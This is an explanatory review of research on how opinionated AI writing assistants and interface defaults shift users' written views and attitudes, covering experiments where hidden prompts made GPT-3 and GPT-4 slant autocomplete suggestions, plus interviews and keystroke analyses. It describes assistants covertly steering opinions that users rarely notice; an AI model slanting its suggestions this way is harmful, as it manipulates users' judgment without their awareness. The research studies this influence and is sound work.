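# How interface defaults and opinionated assistants shift user judgment

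## Defaults, suggestions and what it means to shift a judgment

AI writing and decision assistants offer words, code or answers to people who are still working out their own. Email programs and word processors use these assistants to finish users' sentences. Other products draft whole replies, suggest a programmer's next lines of code or fill in forms before the user does. Psychologists, computer scientists and philosophers study whether this help changes the opinions people write down, the opinions they hold and the decisions they make.

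A writer wants to post a few sentences in reply to an online forum question about whether social media is good for society. She could write them in any of three programs, all running on the same AI model.

In the first program, she types into a box. When she pauses for a second or two, grey text appears at her cursor and continues her sentence, and pressing tab adds it to her post. This is an inline suggestion, meaning text or code that a model offers at the cursor and the user can accept with one key. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) used an editor of this kind, with this same forum question. In the second program, she clicks "reply" and finds a finished post already in the box, ready to edit or send. In the third, the box is empty, and a chat window beside it stays blank until she asks something.

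The interface is everything that determines when, where and how a model's output reaches the user, including what happens if the user does nothing. A default is the outcome that takes effect, or the text that stands, unless the user acts to change it. By this definition, only the finished draft makes the model's text the default, because if she sends it unedited, that text goes out under her name. If she ignores the grey text or never opens the chat, she sends only her own words. Inline suggestions still come close to being defaults. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 19 people who had written with inline suggestions and describes their acceptance of them as "default-like", partly because a single polished continuation can feel like the obvious way forward.

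Labels such as "inline" and "chat" are only rough guides. The editor in *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) puts grey text at the cursor, but only after the writer clicks a button. A chat can also supply a finished draft in one step. In *AnchoredAI* (2025), where people revised essays with different tools, one participant described copying the whole rewritten essay out of the chat window.

### Model, slant and interface

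A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict which words are likely to come next, and it writes by making that prediction repeatedly. Users rarely interact with the model alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from an AI system, which combines one or more models with other parts such as a chat window. Most such systems also have a system prompt, a set of instructions that the company running the service places before the user's text, normally hidden from the user.

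A small amount of hidden text can shift what a model writes. Jakesch and colleagues used GPT-3, an OpenAI model now several generations old, without retraining it. Before each request, their software added a line, which the writers never saw, asking the model to explain why social media is good for society or, for a second group of writers, why it is bad. When a writer argued firmly for the other side, GPT-3's continuations tended to follow the writer, so the researchers added another hidden line just before the writer's latest sentence. The result was an opinionated assistant, meaning one whose output favours one side of a question, by design or by accident.

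The two groups used the same interface and a model with the same capability, meaning the tasks it can perform and how well. Only the slant differed. In practice, slant depends a little on the interface. With the same model and the same hidden lines, raters judged that 86% of the full sentences GPT-3 suggested supported the intended side, compared with 62% of the suggestions that completed a sentence the writer had already begun.

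### Why defaults stick

Psychologists were studying defaults in pension plans and organ donation long before writing assistants existed. *Partitioning Default Effects* (Dinner, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) gives three explanations for why people stay with defaults. The simplest is effort, because changing a default requires people to figure out what they want and to make the change. People may also read a default as a recommendation from whoever set it. Or they may treat it as something they already have, and judge every alternative as a gain or a loss relative to it.

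To compare the explanations, the researchers asked people to imagine that a contractor had fitted their new lights with one type of bulb and would swap it for another with no labour charge. Participants listed their thoughts and then chose. When incandescent bulbs were already installed, 44% chose them, compared with 20% when efficient bulbs were installed. Participants also listed more points in favour of the installed bulb, and listed them earlier. The researchers' explanation is that the reasons someone recalls first make it harder to recall reasons for the other side. In a further experiment, they had some participants begin with the case for the bulb that was not installed, and the default effect almost disappeared.

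These experiments found little support for effort or implied recommendation as explanations, but they tested both weakly. The scenario had already removed most of the effort. To measure implied recommendation, the researchers asked people whether they had chosen a bulb because the contractor seemed to want it, which people may not know about themselves. Dinner and colleagues doubt that any one cause covers every case, and later work supports this view. In *Default as advice?*, a Dutch survey experiment on pension choices, preselecting an option still had a smaller effect after the researchers removed the implied advice. *When and why defaults influence decisions*, which pools many studies, found stronger effects where people took the default as an endorsement.

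All of this applies to the forum post. Rewriting the finished draft takes effort, and the writer may assume that the system knows the subject. Once she sees the draft, she is also likely to ask what is wrong with it before asking what she thinks. That could affect her even if she deletes the draft. *Default pull* reports that a default can influence people's choices even when they do not end up with it, because its presence makes them consider whether they prefer it.

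The remedy depends on which explanation is right. A quick way to clear the draft would help if the problem is effort, and a note saying "this is not a recommendation" would help if it is implied advice. Neither would help much if the problem is the order in which reasons come to mind. In that case, she would have to write down her own reasons first. This is an example of cognitive forcing, researchers' term for designs that make users think or commit to an answer before they see or accept the machine's.

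Automation bias, a related idea, is the tendency to follow a machine's output without checking it enough, including when it is wrong. Bengio and colleagues note that it takes two forms in fields such as aviation. People either miss a problem because the system did not flag it, or act on the system's bad advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, describes a strict way to measure the second form by counting the cases where a person first judged correctly, then abandoned that judgment for the machine's wrong output.

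That count requires a correct answer and a recorded first judgment. The forum question has no agreed answer, and a writer with inline suggestions may not have formed a judgment before the grey text appears. So a study can find that an assistant shifted people's opinions without showing automation bias in this strict sense.

### What the studies measure

Four outcomes recur in this research and are easy to confuse. The expressed view is the opinion that readers find in what a person has written. To measure it, Jakesch and colleagues had 500 people label the sentences in the posts. The held attitude is the opinion a person reports when asked after or apart from the writing. Decision quality is how often people choose correctly when there is a right answer. Skill afterwards is what people can do once the assistant is gone.

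A change in one of these four doesn't establish a change in another. Someone in a hurry can send a draft she half disagrees with without changing her beliefs. Someone else can reject every suggestion, leaving no trace of them in her post, and still come away thinking differently. Skill and decision quality can even move in opposite directions. Bengio and colleagues cite a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower after some months of working with it, though they may still have done better while using it. Product logs often contain none of the four. They record the acceptance rate, the share of displayed suggestions that users accept, and a person may accept a suggestion because it is right, because it is harmless or simply because it was offered.

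Researchers often compare results across studies using the effect size d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals spread around the average. Jakesch and colleagues scored posts from −1 (social media is bad for society) to 1 (it is good). Posts written with an assistant averaged about 0.29 further in the direction of the assistant's slant than posts written without one. The standard deviation was 0.58, so d = 0.5. That is a medium effect by the usual convention, though Jakesch and colleagues call it large. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the assisted group is further toward the assistant's slant than about 69% of the unassisted group.

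The effect on held attitudes, measured in a survey after the writing, was only about d = 0.2, which is small by convention and corresponds to about 58%. The gap between this effect and the effect on expressed views is the reason to distinguish the two. Both effects are differences between groups, so neither shows which individuals shifted.

Research on advice has a measure that works for one person at a time. A participant gives an estimate, sees somebody else's and then gives a final answer. The weight of advice is

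(final − initial) / (advice − initial).

If someone first estimates 40, is advised 70 and settles on 55, she has moved 15 of the 30 points toward the advice, which gives the advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* combined 129 datasets covering 17,296 people and found average weights of 0.32 for advisors described as low in quality, 0.37 for neutral ones and 0.48 for good ones.

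A high weight isn't a fault in itself. When two estimates are independent and made in good faith, their average is usually more accurate than either one, so people who move only a third of the way are often giving up accuracy. In the example, a weight of 0.5 moved her from 40 to 55, which cut her error from 20 to 5 if the true value is 60 but raised it from 0 to 15 if the true value is 40.

The formula also requires an initial estimate, but two of the three forum programs can show the writer the model's words before she has formed one. Studies of inline suggestions and finished drafts therefore have to compare groups instead, which makes it harder to tell who followed the model and who would have written much the same thing anyway.

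### Learning, persuasion and displacement

How far people's judgments shifted doesn't show whether they should have shifted, since someone who changes her mind because of a good argument is no worse off.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines persuasion broadly, as any influence directed at changing what a person believes or does. Rational persuasion works through facts and reasons, and it succeeds only if the evidence stands up to the person's own scrutiny, whereas manipulation deliberately subverts honesty, transparency or autonomy. This distinction suits a propagandist better than an assistant whose slant nobody intended, since a writer using that assistant may still adopt a view she had no reason to adopt, without anyone deliberately influencing her.

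Another common test for manipulation is whether an influence bypasses reason. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) gives testimony as a counterexample, since people take a credible source's word without deliberating, and that is unlikely to count as manipulation. A traveller who trusts a station clerk about which platform to use is still using good judgment.

*The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (Koralus, 2025) has a test that handles such cases better. Roughly, a changed view is still your own if it would hold up under the questions you ought to consider, whoever raises them. In one example, a hurried customer on a food delivery site would normally order fish and vegetables, and would stand by that choice on reflection. A large banner shows what is most popular nearby, and he orders that instead for fear of missing out. Nobody lied to him or took an option away, but he wouldn't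 stand by the choice if he thought about it briefly. Defaults can pass the same test. Someone who stocked the fridge with care can eat whatever is in it and still endorse the choice on reflection. The test is hard to apply in practice because a researcher would have to ask the questions to find out whether the view holds, and few experiments do this.

It also matters whether the result matches what the person values. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, imagine someone who cares about a forest and, short of time, asks an AI to draft a public comment on a plan to clear it. If the comment misstates her position, her beliefs and values haven't changed, but her action no longer expresses them. They distinguish this from mere deference and from losing a skill, which need not harm anyone. By their definition, a person who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is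 no worse off.

Judgment is preserved when the result follows the person's own considered reasons and errors get caught, and displaced when the result follows the model's output instead. Suppose the forum writer starts out critical of social media, and the model suggests a line about people who keep in touch with family abroad. She thinks of her own relatives, decides the point is fair and softens her post. Her expressed view and held attitude have both moved toward the model, but this is ordinary learning. If she sends the finished draft unread, her judgment has been displaced, even if she agrees with everything in it.

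Someone who learns from advice should also be able to work out more on her own later. *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System* (Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt, 2025) calls this a neglected advantage of taking advice, because earlier research concentrated on the answers people give immediately after receiving it.

If an experiment randomly gives two groups opposite slants and they reach different conclusions, that difference alone doesn't show that the assistant did their thinking for them. Two careful readers who each see half of a fair debate will also reach different conclusions, and each will have sound reasons. Better evidence would come from planting errors to see who catches them, or from asking people to defend their new view against the arguments they never saw.

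It is still unclear how much of the outcome depends on the interface and how much on the model. If it depends mostly on the interface, the same model can strengthen a writer's judgment when she drafts first and then asks the chat for the best objection, and displace it when the same sentences are already in the box as a finished reply. Models then couldn't be sorted into those that support thinking and those that replace it, and a school or an employer choosing an assistant would learn little from tests of the model alone. If the outcome depends mostly on the model's capability or slant, a better interface will protect people less than its designers hope. Separating these explanations requires changing the interface while keeping the model, or the reverse, whereas Jakesch and colleagues kept both and reversed the slant.

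## Experiments on writing with an assistant that takes sides

Research on slanted suggestions began with restaurant reviews written on phone keyboards. Keyboards already predicted the next word, and some prototypes predicted whole phrases. Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2018) asked in *Sentiment Bias in Predictive Text Recommendations Results in Biased Writing* whether the sentiment of those phrases affects the sentiment of what people write.

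The researchers first tested whether ordinary text predictions tend to be positive or negative. They trained a phrase predictor on Yelp restaurant reviews, with equal numbers at each star rating, and had crowd workers compare its predictions with the words that real reviewers had written at the same point. At the start of sentences, the workers picked the predicted phrase as the more positive one in 164 of 263 cases. The researchers hadn't designed the predictor to favor positive phrases and weren't sure why it did. One guess was that even one-star reviews contain pleasant phrases, such as a mention of a friend who recommended the place. Single-word predictions were not clearly more positive or negative than the reviewers' own words.

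In the main experiment, 38 people each named two places where their experience had been better than average and two where it had been worse. They gave each place a star rating, then reviewed all four on their phones. The keyboard's suggestions were skewed toward positive phrases for two reviews and toward negative ones for the other two. Raters scored each sentence from 0 to 2 for positive content. Reviews written with the positive keyboard averaged 1.22, compared with 0.98 for the others (p = 0.0007). This difference was about three-quarters as large as the one associated with an extra star in the writer's own rating. Negative content didn't differ, but this was a poor test because even the "negative" keyboard's phrases were slightly positive on average.

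When the writers rated each place again afterwards, their ratings had risen by 0.27 stars with the positive keyboard and by 0.10 with the negative one, a difference too small to tell from chance in a group of 38. The views they expressed had shifted, but it remained unclear whether their actual attitudes had too. *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing* (2020), by the same team, found that people wrote shorter and more predictable image captions when they had suggestions.

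### Twice the odds of arguing the model's side

Jakesch and colleagues studied a public issue with a much larger group. They recruited 1,506 American adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and asked them to write at least five sentences on the forum question about social media. They randomly assigned 507 people to write alone, 508 to write with GPT-3 secretly instructed to favour social media, and 491 to write with GPT-3 secretly instructed to criticise it. The suggestions were at least two sentences long and appeared letter by letter, as if someone were typing. People could accept them one word at a time.

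The people who wrote alone were slightly critical of social media, arguing that it is bad in 38% of their sentences and good in 28%. Those with the favourable assistant were 2.04 times as likely to argue that it is good, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true values that fit the data) of 1.83 to 2.30. Those with the critical assistant were 2.0 times as likely to argue that it is bad (1.79 to 2.24).

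These figures come from a logistic regression, which works in odds, so they are best read as a doubling of the odds. Doubling the odds raises a 28% share of sentences to about 44%, which is less than double.

Attitudes moved less. After the writing task and some other questions, everyone answered "Overall, would you say social media is good for society?" Of the people who had written alone, 35% said yes, compared with 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant. The effect was d = 0.22 for the favourable assistant and d = 0.19 for the critical one. With around 500 people in each group, sampling error alone is about ±0.12, so the direction of the effects is fairly secure, but their true size could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.3.

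Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestions, wrote about 25% jointly with the model, and took 11.5% from it whole. One person in four accepted no suggestions, while one in ten let the model write more than three-quarters of the post. By a rough calculation, the joint and wholly accepted sentences could account for well over half of the shift in expressed views, if they favored the model's side about as often as its suggestions did. That wouldn't show that people accepted suggestions carelessly, because they may have read them and agreed.

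Jakesch and colleagues used writing time to look for carelessness. Posts shifted by 0.38 on the scale from −1 to 1 (interval 0.31 to 0.45) among people who finished in under 160 seconds, and by 0.20 (0.13 to 0.27), or d = 0.34, among those who took four to six minutes. The effect was larger among people who wrote quickly, but it was still clear among those who had ample time for five sentences. The comparison can't show how much slowing down would protect any particular person, because participants chose their own pace and the slower ones may have had more to say or firmer views.

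Few participants noticed the slant. Only 10% said the suggestions were unbalanced when the assistant argued for the side they already favoured, compared with 30% when it argued against them. Even in the second group, more than half called the suggestions "balanced and reasonable", though someone could agree with that description because the suggestions were reasonable, without having thought much about balance. Also, not every suggestion took the intended side.

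Still, people were no better at detecting the assistant's influence on themselves. About 34% of those whose view it supported said it had inspired or changed their argument, compared with about 20% of those whose view it opposed. They also thought well of the assistant, and only 15% of those whose view it opposed said it lacked knowledge or expertise.

### What the 2023 design leaves open

The researchers didn't ask for opinions before the writing, because people who have just committed to a position may defend it. Random assignment largely makes up for the missing baseline when comparing groups, since groups of 500 should start with nearly the same average opinion, but it can't show whose opinions changed. The ten extra people in every hundred who said that social media is good might have been critics beforehand, or they might have been undecided. Changing a critic's mind would be much more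 impressive than swaying someone who had never thought much about the matter.

As a substitute, participants reported at the end what they had believed before the task. The assistant had affected those answers too, by 14% of a standard deviation, possibly because some people misremembered their old view as closer to their new one. That would help explain why so few thought the assistant had changed anything.

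The control group had no assistant, so any comparison with it mixes the effect of having an assistant with the effect of its slant. A neutral assistant would have separated the two. But the two assisted groups differed only in slant, so comparing them with each other avoids this problem. Their posts were about 0.58 apart, which is a full standard deviation, and their attitudes were about 0.4 standard deviations apart. The shifts away from the control group were also nearly equal in the two directions, so merely having an assistant doesn't seem to have made people more positive or more negative about social media. A neutral assistant could also have shown the effect of ordinary suggestions, for instance whether they pull everyone toward the middle.

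Jakesch and colleagues deliberately gave the assistant a strong slant to find out what an opinionated model could do. They expect most products to have weaker and less consistent slants. They also point out that their participants used the assistant only once, in a task that took about six minutes on average, whereas users of a real product would use the same model repeatedly. A weaker slant would reduce the effect and repeated use might increase it, but a single session can't show which matters more.

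### Suggestions against a list of the same arguments

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, *Science Advances*, March 2026) reports two further experiments with 2,582 people. The researchers preregistered both, recording their plans before they collected the data. Four of the six authors had also worked on the 2023 study, so this follow-up isn't an independent check on it.

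The first experiment tested an alternative explanation, that the 2023 participants had changed their minds just because they read some good arguments. According to Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, a report for the psychology news site PsyPost, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised testing in education. Some wrote alone. Others saw suggested continuations of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that the researchers had set up to favour such tests. A third group had no suggestions but read a fixed list of the model's arguments before writing.

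Everyone then gave opinions on testing and, to disguise the study's purpose, on unrelated subjects. On a scale from 1 to 5, people who had written with the suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the view the suggestions favored than people who had written alone. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* (2026) gives a similar figure. Neither report includes a standard deviation or a confidence interval, so the shift can't be converted into an effect size and compared with the d of about 0.2 from 2023.

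The suggestions also had a stronger influence than the list. The 2023 experiment lacked this kind of comparison, which keeps the side and source of the arguments the same but changes how they reach the writer. If people had only been learning facts about testing, the list should have worked about as well, so the interface seems to add to the arguments' influence.

It is harder to say which part of the interface causes this effect. People read the list once, before writing, whereas the suggestions appeared repeatedly as they paused during writing, continued their own sentences and could be accepted with the tab key. Any of these differences could explain the result. The amount of text may also have differed, since people who pause more often see more suggestions. A further experiment could keep the list on the screen for the whole task, or show grey text that people cannot accept. If that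 grey text had the full effect, the tab key would not be needed to explain it.

Two abstracts of this work describe the result differently. An earlier preprint, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, concludes that the added information does not fully explain the influence. The later abstract goes further and attributes part of the influence to assistants leading people to put biased viewpoints into their own writing. The comparison with the list directly supports the first conclusion. The second is a plausible interpretation, but the list differed from the suggestions in too many ways for the comparison to establish it.

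The comparison can't show whether the assistant displaced people's judgment, because two explanations predict the same survey answers. If an argument persuades more people when it is suggested mid-sentence than when it appears in a list, one explanation is that some of them were swayed by something unrelated to its merits. The other is that people may skim a list and forget it, and think carefully about an argument only when they have to decide whether it belongs in their essay. In that case, the suggestions would have worked better because they made people think harder.

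### People who accepted nothing

About 30% of participants in the first experiment accepted no suggested text. Dolan, Science News and Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* (2026) all report that these participants' attitudes shifted too. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that attitudes shifted "even including" these people, which, taken literally, is a weaker claim about the average across all participants. If the 30% hadn't shifted at all, the other 70% would have needed to move by about 0.7 points to produce the overall shift of half a point.

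The stronger version would also have to account for self-selection among the people who accepted no suggestions. Jakesch and colleagues found that participants accepted fewer suggestions when they disagreed with the model. People who accepted nothing from an assistant that favoured testing were therefore probably more sceptical of testing to begin with, and comparing them with the whole control group would tend to hide a shift toward the model's view. Measuring opinions beforehand would solve part of this problem, because researchers could then compare each person's views before and after.

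If the stronger version is right, the shift in attitudes still needs an explanation, and Williams-Ceci lists three candidates. In cognitive dissonance, people adjust an opinion to fit what they have written. In self-perception, they infer from what they have written that they must believe it. In biased scanning, one side's points are easier to recall when they take the survey. The first two require a person to have written something on the model's side, while the third only requires having read it. A shift among people who accepted no suggestions therefore fits biased scanning most easily. It doesn't rule out the others, because a person can decline a suggestion and still type the same idea in their own words. Bhat and colleagues describe how suggestions anchored writers' thoughts around particular framings and influenced what felt natural to write next, though their evidence about the writing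 process is not strictly causal.

### Warnings before and after

The second experiment corrected the most obvious weakness of the 2023 design by collecting its 1,097 participants' opinions weeks before they wrote anything. They then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant now ran on GPT-4, a more advanced model, and leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. In an example from Science News, a participant in the death penalty task typed "In my view," and the assistant continued that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment's ban on cruel and unusual punishment. Pressing one key would add both the position and the reason to the participant's text.

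According to Dolan, people who wrote with the assistant moved from their earlier opinions toward its side, while the control group, who wrote alone, didn't move. Opinions drift between any two surveys, and people who gave an extreme answer the first time tend to give a milder one the second, but both would have affected the control group too.

Some participants were told before writing that the assistant was biased, and others were told immediately afterwards. Neither message reduced the shift. Mor Naaman, the Cornell University professor who worked on both studies, told Scientific American that "nothing helped". Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the team had expected the advance warning to work, partly because similar warnings have had some success against misinformation.

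A result like this can't prove that warnings do nothing. The experiment needed at least four groups (no assistant, no warning, warning before, warning after), which leaves about 270 people in each if the groups were equal. With groups of that size, the experiment would probably have detected a warning that removed the assistant's whole effect, but it could easily have missed one that removed a fifth of it.

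Even so, the failure counts against implied advice as the main explanation. It fits better with an explanation based on the order in which reasons come to mind, since a writer who knows the assistant is slanted still has only its arguments fresh in her memory. She also can't easily correct for an influence she doesn't believe has happened. Most participants denied that the assistant had affected their thinking, and about three-quarters of those with AI support called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News.

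Williams-Ceci wonders whether a message would work only if it appeared alongside the suggestions as people write. Naaman writes down his own thoughts before asking AI for help, a form of cognitive forcing that neither experiment tested.

### Evidence from other teams

No independent team appears to have published a direct replication of the 2023 or 2026 experiments. The closest independent studies use a different task, interface or kind of slant.

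Baumler and Daumé (2024), in *When Stereotypes GTG*, studied single-word predictions on a phone keyboard. Their 414 participants each continued seven short stories from a given opening, such as a visit to the doctor or the first hundred days of a new president. Of the participants, 74 wrote without predictions and 340 received them from a language model instructed either to follow a stereotype or to go against it. The model might suggest words that made the president a man in one story and words that made the doctor a woman in another.

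Predictions against the stereotype often changed the stories. People who wrote alone made the president a man about 15 times as often as a woman, and the ratio fell to 2.4 with predictions that favoured a woman. For a detective's partner, it fell from 6.4 to 1.4. The increase in female partners was d = 0.59, close to the 0.5 that Jakesch and colleagues found for expressed views. But men remained more common than women as presidents, doctors and detectives, even when every relevant prediction suggested a woman. Predictions that followed the stereotype made no significant difference compared with writing alone.

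Baumler and Daumé, working independently with a different interface and a different kind of content, also found that slanted predictions change what people write. They found that the effect depends on where writers start, too. Jakesch and colleagues had picked a question on which people were fairly evenly divided, so opinions had room to move in both directions. Most of Baumler and Daumé's writers already imagined a man as president, so predictions of a man could change little, and writers resisted predictions of a woman. In the detective story, people were clearly less likely to accept a word if it would make the partner a woman (d = 0.48).

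Baumler and Daumé also used these data to make a rough estimate of the effect of a milder slant. In 2023, 26.3% of detectives in the United States were women. They estimate that if a model suggested a woman in 26.3% of stories, people would write only 17.7% female detectives, and that it would have to suggest one in 52.2% of stories for people to match the real share. They projected these figures by drawing a straight line between their two extreme conditions. They didn't test whether the writers' beliefs about men and women changed.

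A model's slant can also affect writers when the model has no hidden instructions. Baumler and Daumé cite Agarwal and colleagues, who found that Indian writers using a Western-centric model described Indian festivals and foods in more generic or exotic terms. They also cite Dhillon and colleagues, who found that suggestions influence opinions, especially when the suggestions are whole paragraphs.

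The closest independent test of attitude change used a chat. In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), American Republicans and Democrats talked freely with a model that leaned liberal, leaned conservative or was neutral, without knowing which they had. They reported their opinions on two fairly obscure political topics beforehand, and in a separate task they divided up a budget. The study therefore included the earlier measurement and the neutral assistant that were missing in 2023. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), a study of gender bias in student writing, reports that participants' opinions and budget allocations shifted toward the model's stance. This makes it more believable that slanted models move attitudes, but it can't show that inline suggestions do, because people in a chat ask for the model's contribution and read it as someone else's words.

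The one apparent null result is a German-language experiment from 2023, in which students wrote peer reviews with AI help and their texts showed no gender bias. *Contaminated Collaboration* cites it and describes the evidence on whether assistants pass bias to writers as mixed. But the AI's suggestions in that experiment had no significant gender bias either, so it provides little evidence about the effect of biased suggestions.

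### Four objections

Participants might have guessed what the researchers expected and acted accordingly. To reduce this risk, Arnold and colleagues (2018) avoided the words "suggestion" and "recommendation", which could imply that the experimenters wanted people to write the phrases shown, and told participants that the phrases were "shortcuts" for faster typing. In the 2023 study, only about 14% of participants, when asked about its purpose, mentioned that it might concern the assistant's effect on opinions. The 2026 warnings provide a better test, although the researchers included them for another reason. Telling people that an assistant is biased gives them a strong clue to the study's purpose. If guessing the purpose caused the results, the warned groups should have behaved differently from the rest, but their attitudes shifted just as much. Some people may still have resisted after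 the warning while others did what they thought the researchers wanted, so that the two effects cancelled out.

A subtler objection, and one that is harder to dismiss, is that participants may have taken the grey text as an example of the answer wanted, even if they had not guessed the study's purpose. Users of a real product might also take a suggested reply as the normal one. If so, this tendency would be part of the effect rather than a flaw in the experiment.

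Baumler and Daumé warn that studies of phrase and paragraph suggestions may overestimate the influence, because crowd workers have less reason than ordinary users to make sure that accepted text says what they mean. Jakesch and colleagues paid $1.50 for a task of about six minutes, which gives people a reason to finish quickly. Baumler and Daumé's own study supports the concern, since 28.5% of participants with predictions accepted them for more than 90% of the words in at least one story, even after being told that accepting predictions exclusively and very quickly might affect their pay. Arnold and colleagues reran their analysis without such participants and got the same overall results, though from only 38 people.

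Haste probably inflates the effects on expressed views, as the 2023 results for fast writers suggest, but it is a weaker explanation for the attitude results. Someone who presses tab to get through the task has no obvious reason to favour the model's side in a survey a few minutes later, unless writing the words had some effect on them. Remote studies have another problem, which probably makes the effects look smaller. Participants at home can open a second AI in another window, and those in the control group who do so are no longer writing alone. *Contaminated Collaboration* avoided this by bringing its writers into a laboratory.

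It is also possible that the assistants move only weakly held opinions. Jakesch and colleagues chose their topic partly because few people have entrenched views on it, and said that their result might not extend to topics where people do. The death penalty and felon voting are more demanding tests, and the shift in the second experiment of 2026 counts against this explanation. But that experiment covered four topics, and the combined result could hide a large shift on genetically modified organisms and a small one on the death penalty. The reviewers in Arnold and colleagues' study wrote about visits they remembered, and any change in their ratings was too small to detect. It is impossible to say whether this was because they had experience to go on or because there were only 38 of them.

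The most serious of these gaps is that neither study followed up with participants. Both measured attitudes shortly after people had finished writing, when the model's arguments were still fresh. Jakesch and colleagues thought the shift was probably temporary and no greater than the usual effect of advertising. In Science News, Naaman raises the prospect of a biased model deciding an election, for which "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania". The shift would then have to last until polling day, survive the opposing messages voters hear, and change votes as well as survey answers. The experiments measured none of these things. Repetition could make up for some fading, since people who write with an assistant every day would be exposed again before the last effect wore off. An eight-week field experiment has since tested repeated exposure, though with a chatbot instead of inline suggestions,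 and found little effect on political views.

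## What keystroke logs and interviews show about how the shift happens

Essays and survey answers show where people ended up, but not how their views shifted during the few minutes they spent writing. To reconstruct that process, Bhat and colleagues had 19 people in the United States and Britain write about social media with a slanted GPT-3 assistant, then interviewed each of them over video immediately afterwards. The interviewer replayed the writer's session, including every suggestion, and paused at key moments to ask what the writer had been thinking. The researchers also analysed keystroke logs from 1,291 sessions.

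Those logs come from the 2023 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, and three of the four researchers who analyzed them had worked on that experiment. Because the analysis covers the same participants, it isn't a second test of whether the effect exists.

### One writer from start to finish

Bhat and colleagues found what they call "reactive writing", in which people get their ideas by responding to the model's text instead of searching their own memory. They divide it into three stages, and one participant, P7, described all three.

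P7 planned to write that social media helps people with particular interests, drawing on experience of discussing hobbies and philosophy there. P7 had only started typing when the assistant supplied text "along the lines of what I was thinking". In this first stage, attention capture, suggestions appeared during pauses, when people also plan their next sentence. P6, a trained writer, said, "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence," and began typing fast to keep the suggestions away.

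In the second stage, the writer stops asking "What do I think about this?" and starts asking "Do I agree with this suggestion?" Several participants pointed out that the new question takes less effort, and many of them had a low threshold for agreeing. P7 accepted two sentences that "weren't things that I would have written myself" because they didn't contradict the argument P7 had in mind. P7 found another suggestion "fine" but rejected it to make the point in different words.

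The third stage is personalisation. The assistant had proposed "overall, social media is good for society", and P7 deleted "overall" because they were unsure whether the good outweighs the bad. P7 also found the accepted sentences generic and decided to explain how social media connects people around the world. "I wanted to elaborate on 'why' I said it," P7 recalled. P7 added the personal experience only after that.

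P7 started from an experience and ended up using it to support a claim that the model had written. Even with "overall" deleted, the sentence still asserts that social media is good for society, and a reader would probably label it as favourable. It doesn't show P7's doubt about the balance of good and bad.

P7 already leaned toward the assistant's view, so the suggestions mostly changed what P7 emphasized. P15 intended to write more about the positives, but accepted critical suggestions about fake news, mental health and harassment because they "weren't wrong". P1 came to think that social media has more cons than pros, and recalled "thinking less about the pros" as the suggestions continued. P5 and P12 disagreed with their assistants and argued back, but they were still writing about points the model had raised.

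These accounts depend on memory, and the interviewer's questions may have shaped them. The replay could remind people what was on the screen, but not what they had been thinking. The interview guide included "What did the suggestion make you think?" and "What were you planning to write here instead?" Someone who had no definite plan might invent one to answer the second question. Bhat and colleagues mostly refer to "many" or "some" participants without giving counts, so the interviews are good evidence of how suggestions can redirect a writer but not of how often this happens.

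### Time and topics in 1,291 sessions

On average, people with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner, in about 249 seconds instead of 269. The median writer accepted 28 words of a 112-word post and saved about 24 seconds, or 10%. Reading suggestions may take up time that people would otherwise spend thinking and typing, which would explain why they saved so little time relative to the amount of text they accepted.

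Suggestions were on the screen for 109 to 112 seconds on average, more than two-fifths of the session. The researchers estimated that the pauses of the control group, who had no suggestions, would have triggered them for 72 seconds. They attribute the remaining 40 seconds or so to evaluating the model's text, though for part of that time participants may have been waiting for the text to finish appearing or pressing tab for each word.

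The time comparison has two other weaknesses. After removing faulty records and sessions with unusual timings, the researchers kept 91% of the control group but only 83% of the assisted groups, so they were no longer comparing quite the same groups that random assignment had created. The degrees of freedom in their writing-time regression also imply 1,515 sessions, more than the 1,506 in the original experiment. The saving was probably small, but the 7.5% estimate is less exact than it looks.

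To trace ideas, the researchers used language models to sort the suggestions and the participants' text into 20 topics. "Addiction and distraction", for example, made up 18.6% of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5% of the text of posts written with it. Across all topics and both assistants, a topic that took up 10 percentage points more of the suggestions took up about 6.4 points more of the posts.

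Much of that is text that people accepted, so Bhat and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the words people had typed themselves. The link weakened from 6.4 points to 2.4 but remained. For an individual writer, each suggestion on a topic was associated with about 4.4 more words on that topic, about two of which the writer had typed. Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic was associated with roughly four times the odds that the topic appeared in the post, and 1.65 times the odds that the writer typed anything about it (95% confidence interval 1.50 to 1.82).

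These figures are correlations, and the influence could have run the other way. GPT-3 continued whatever the writer had typed, so a writer who brought up bullying was likely to get suggestions about bullying. The analysis totaled topics over the whole session and didn't separate suggestions that came before the writer's own sentence from those that came after it.

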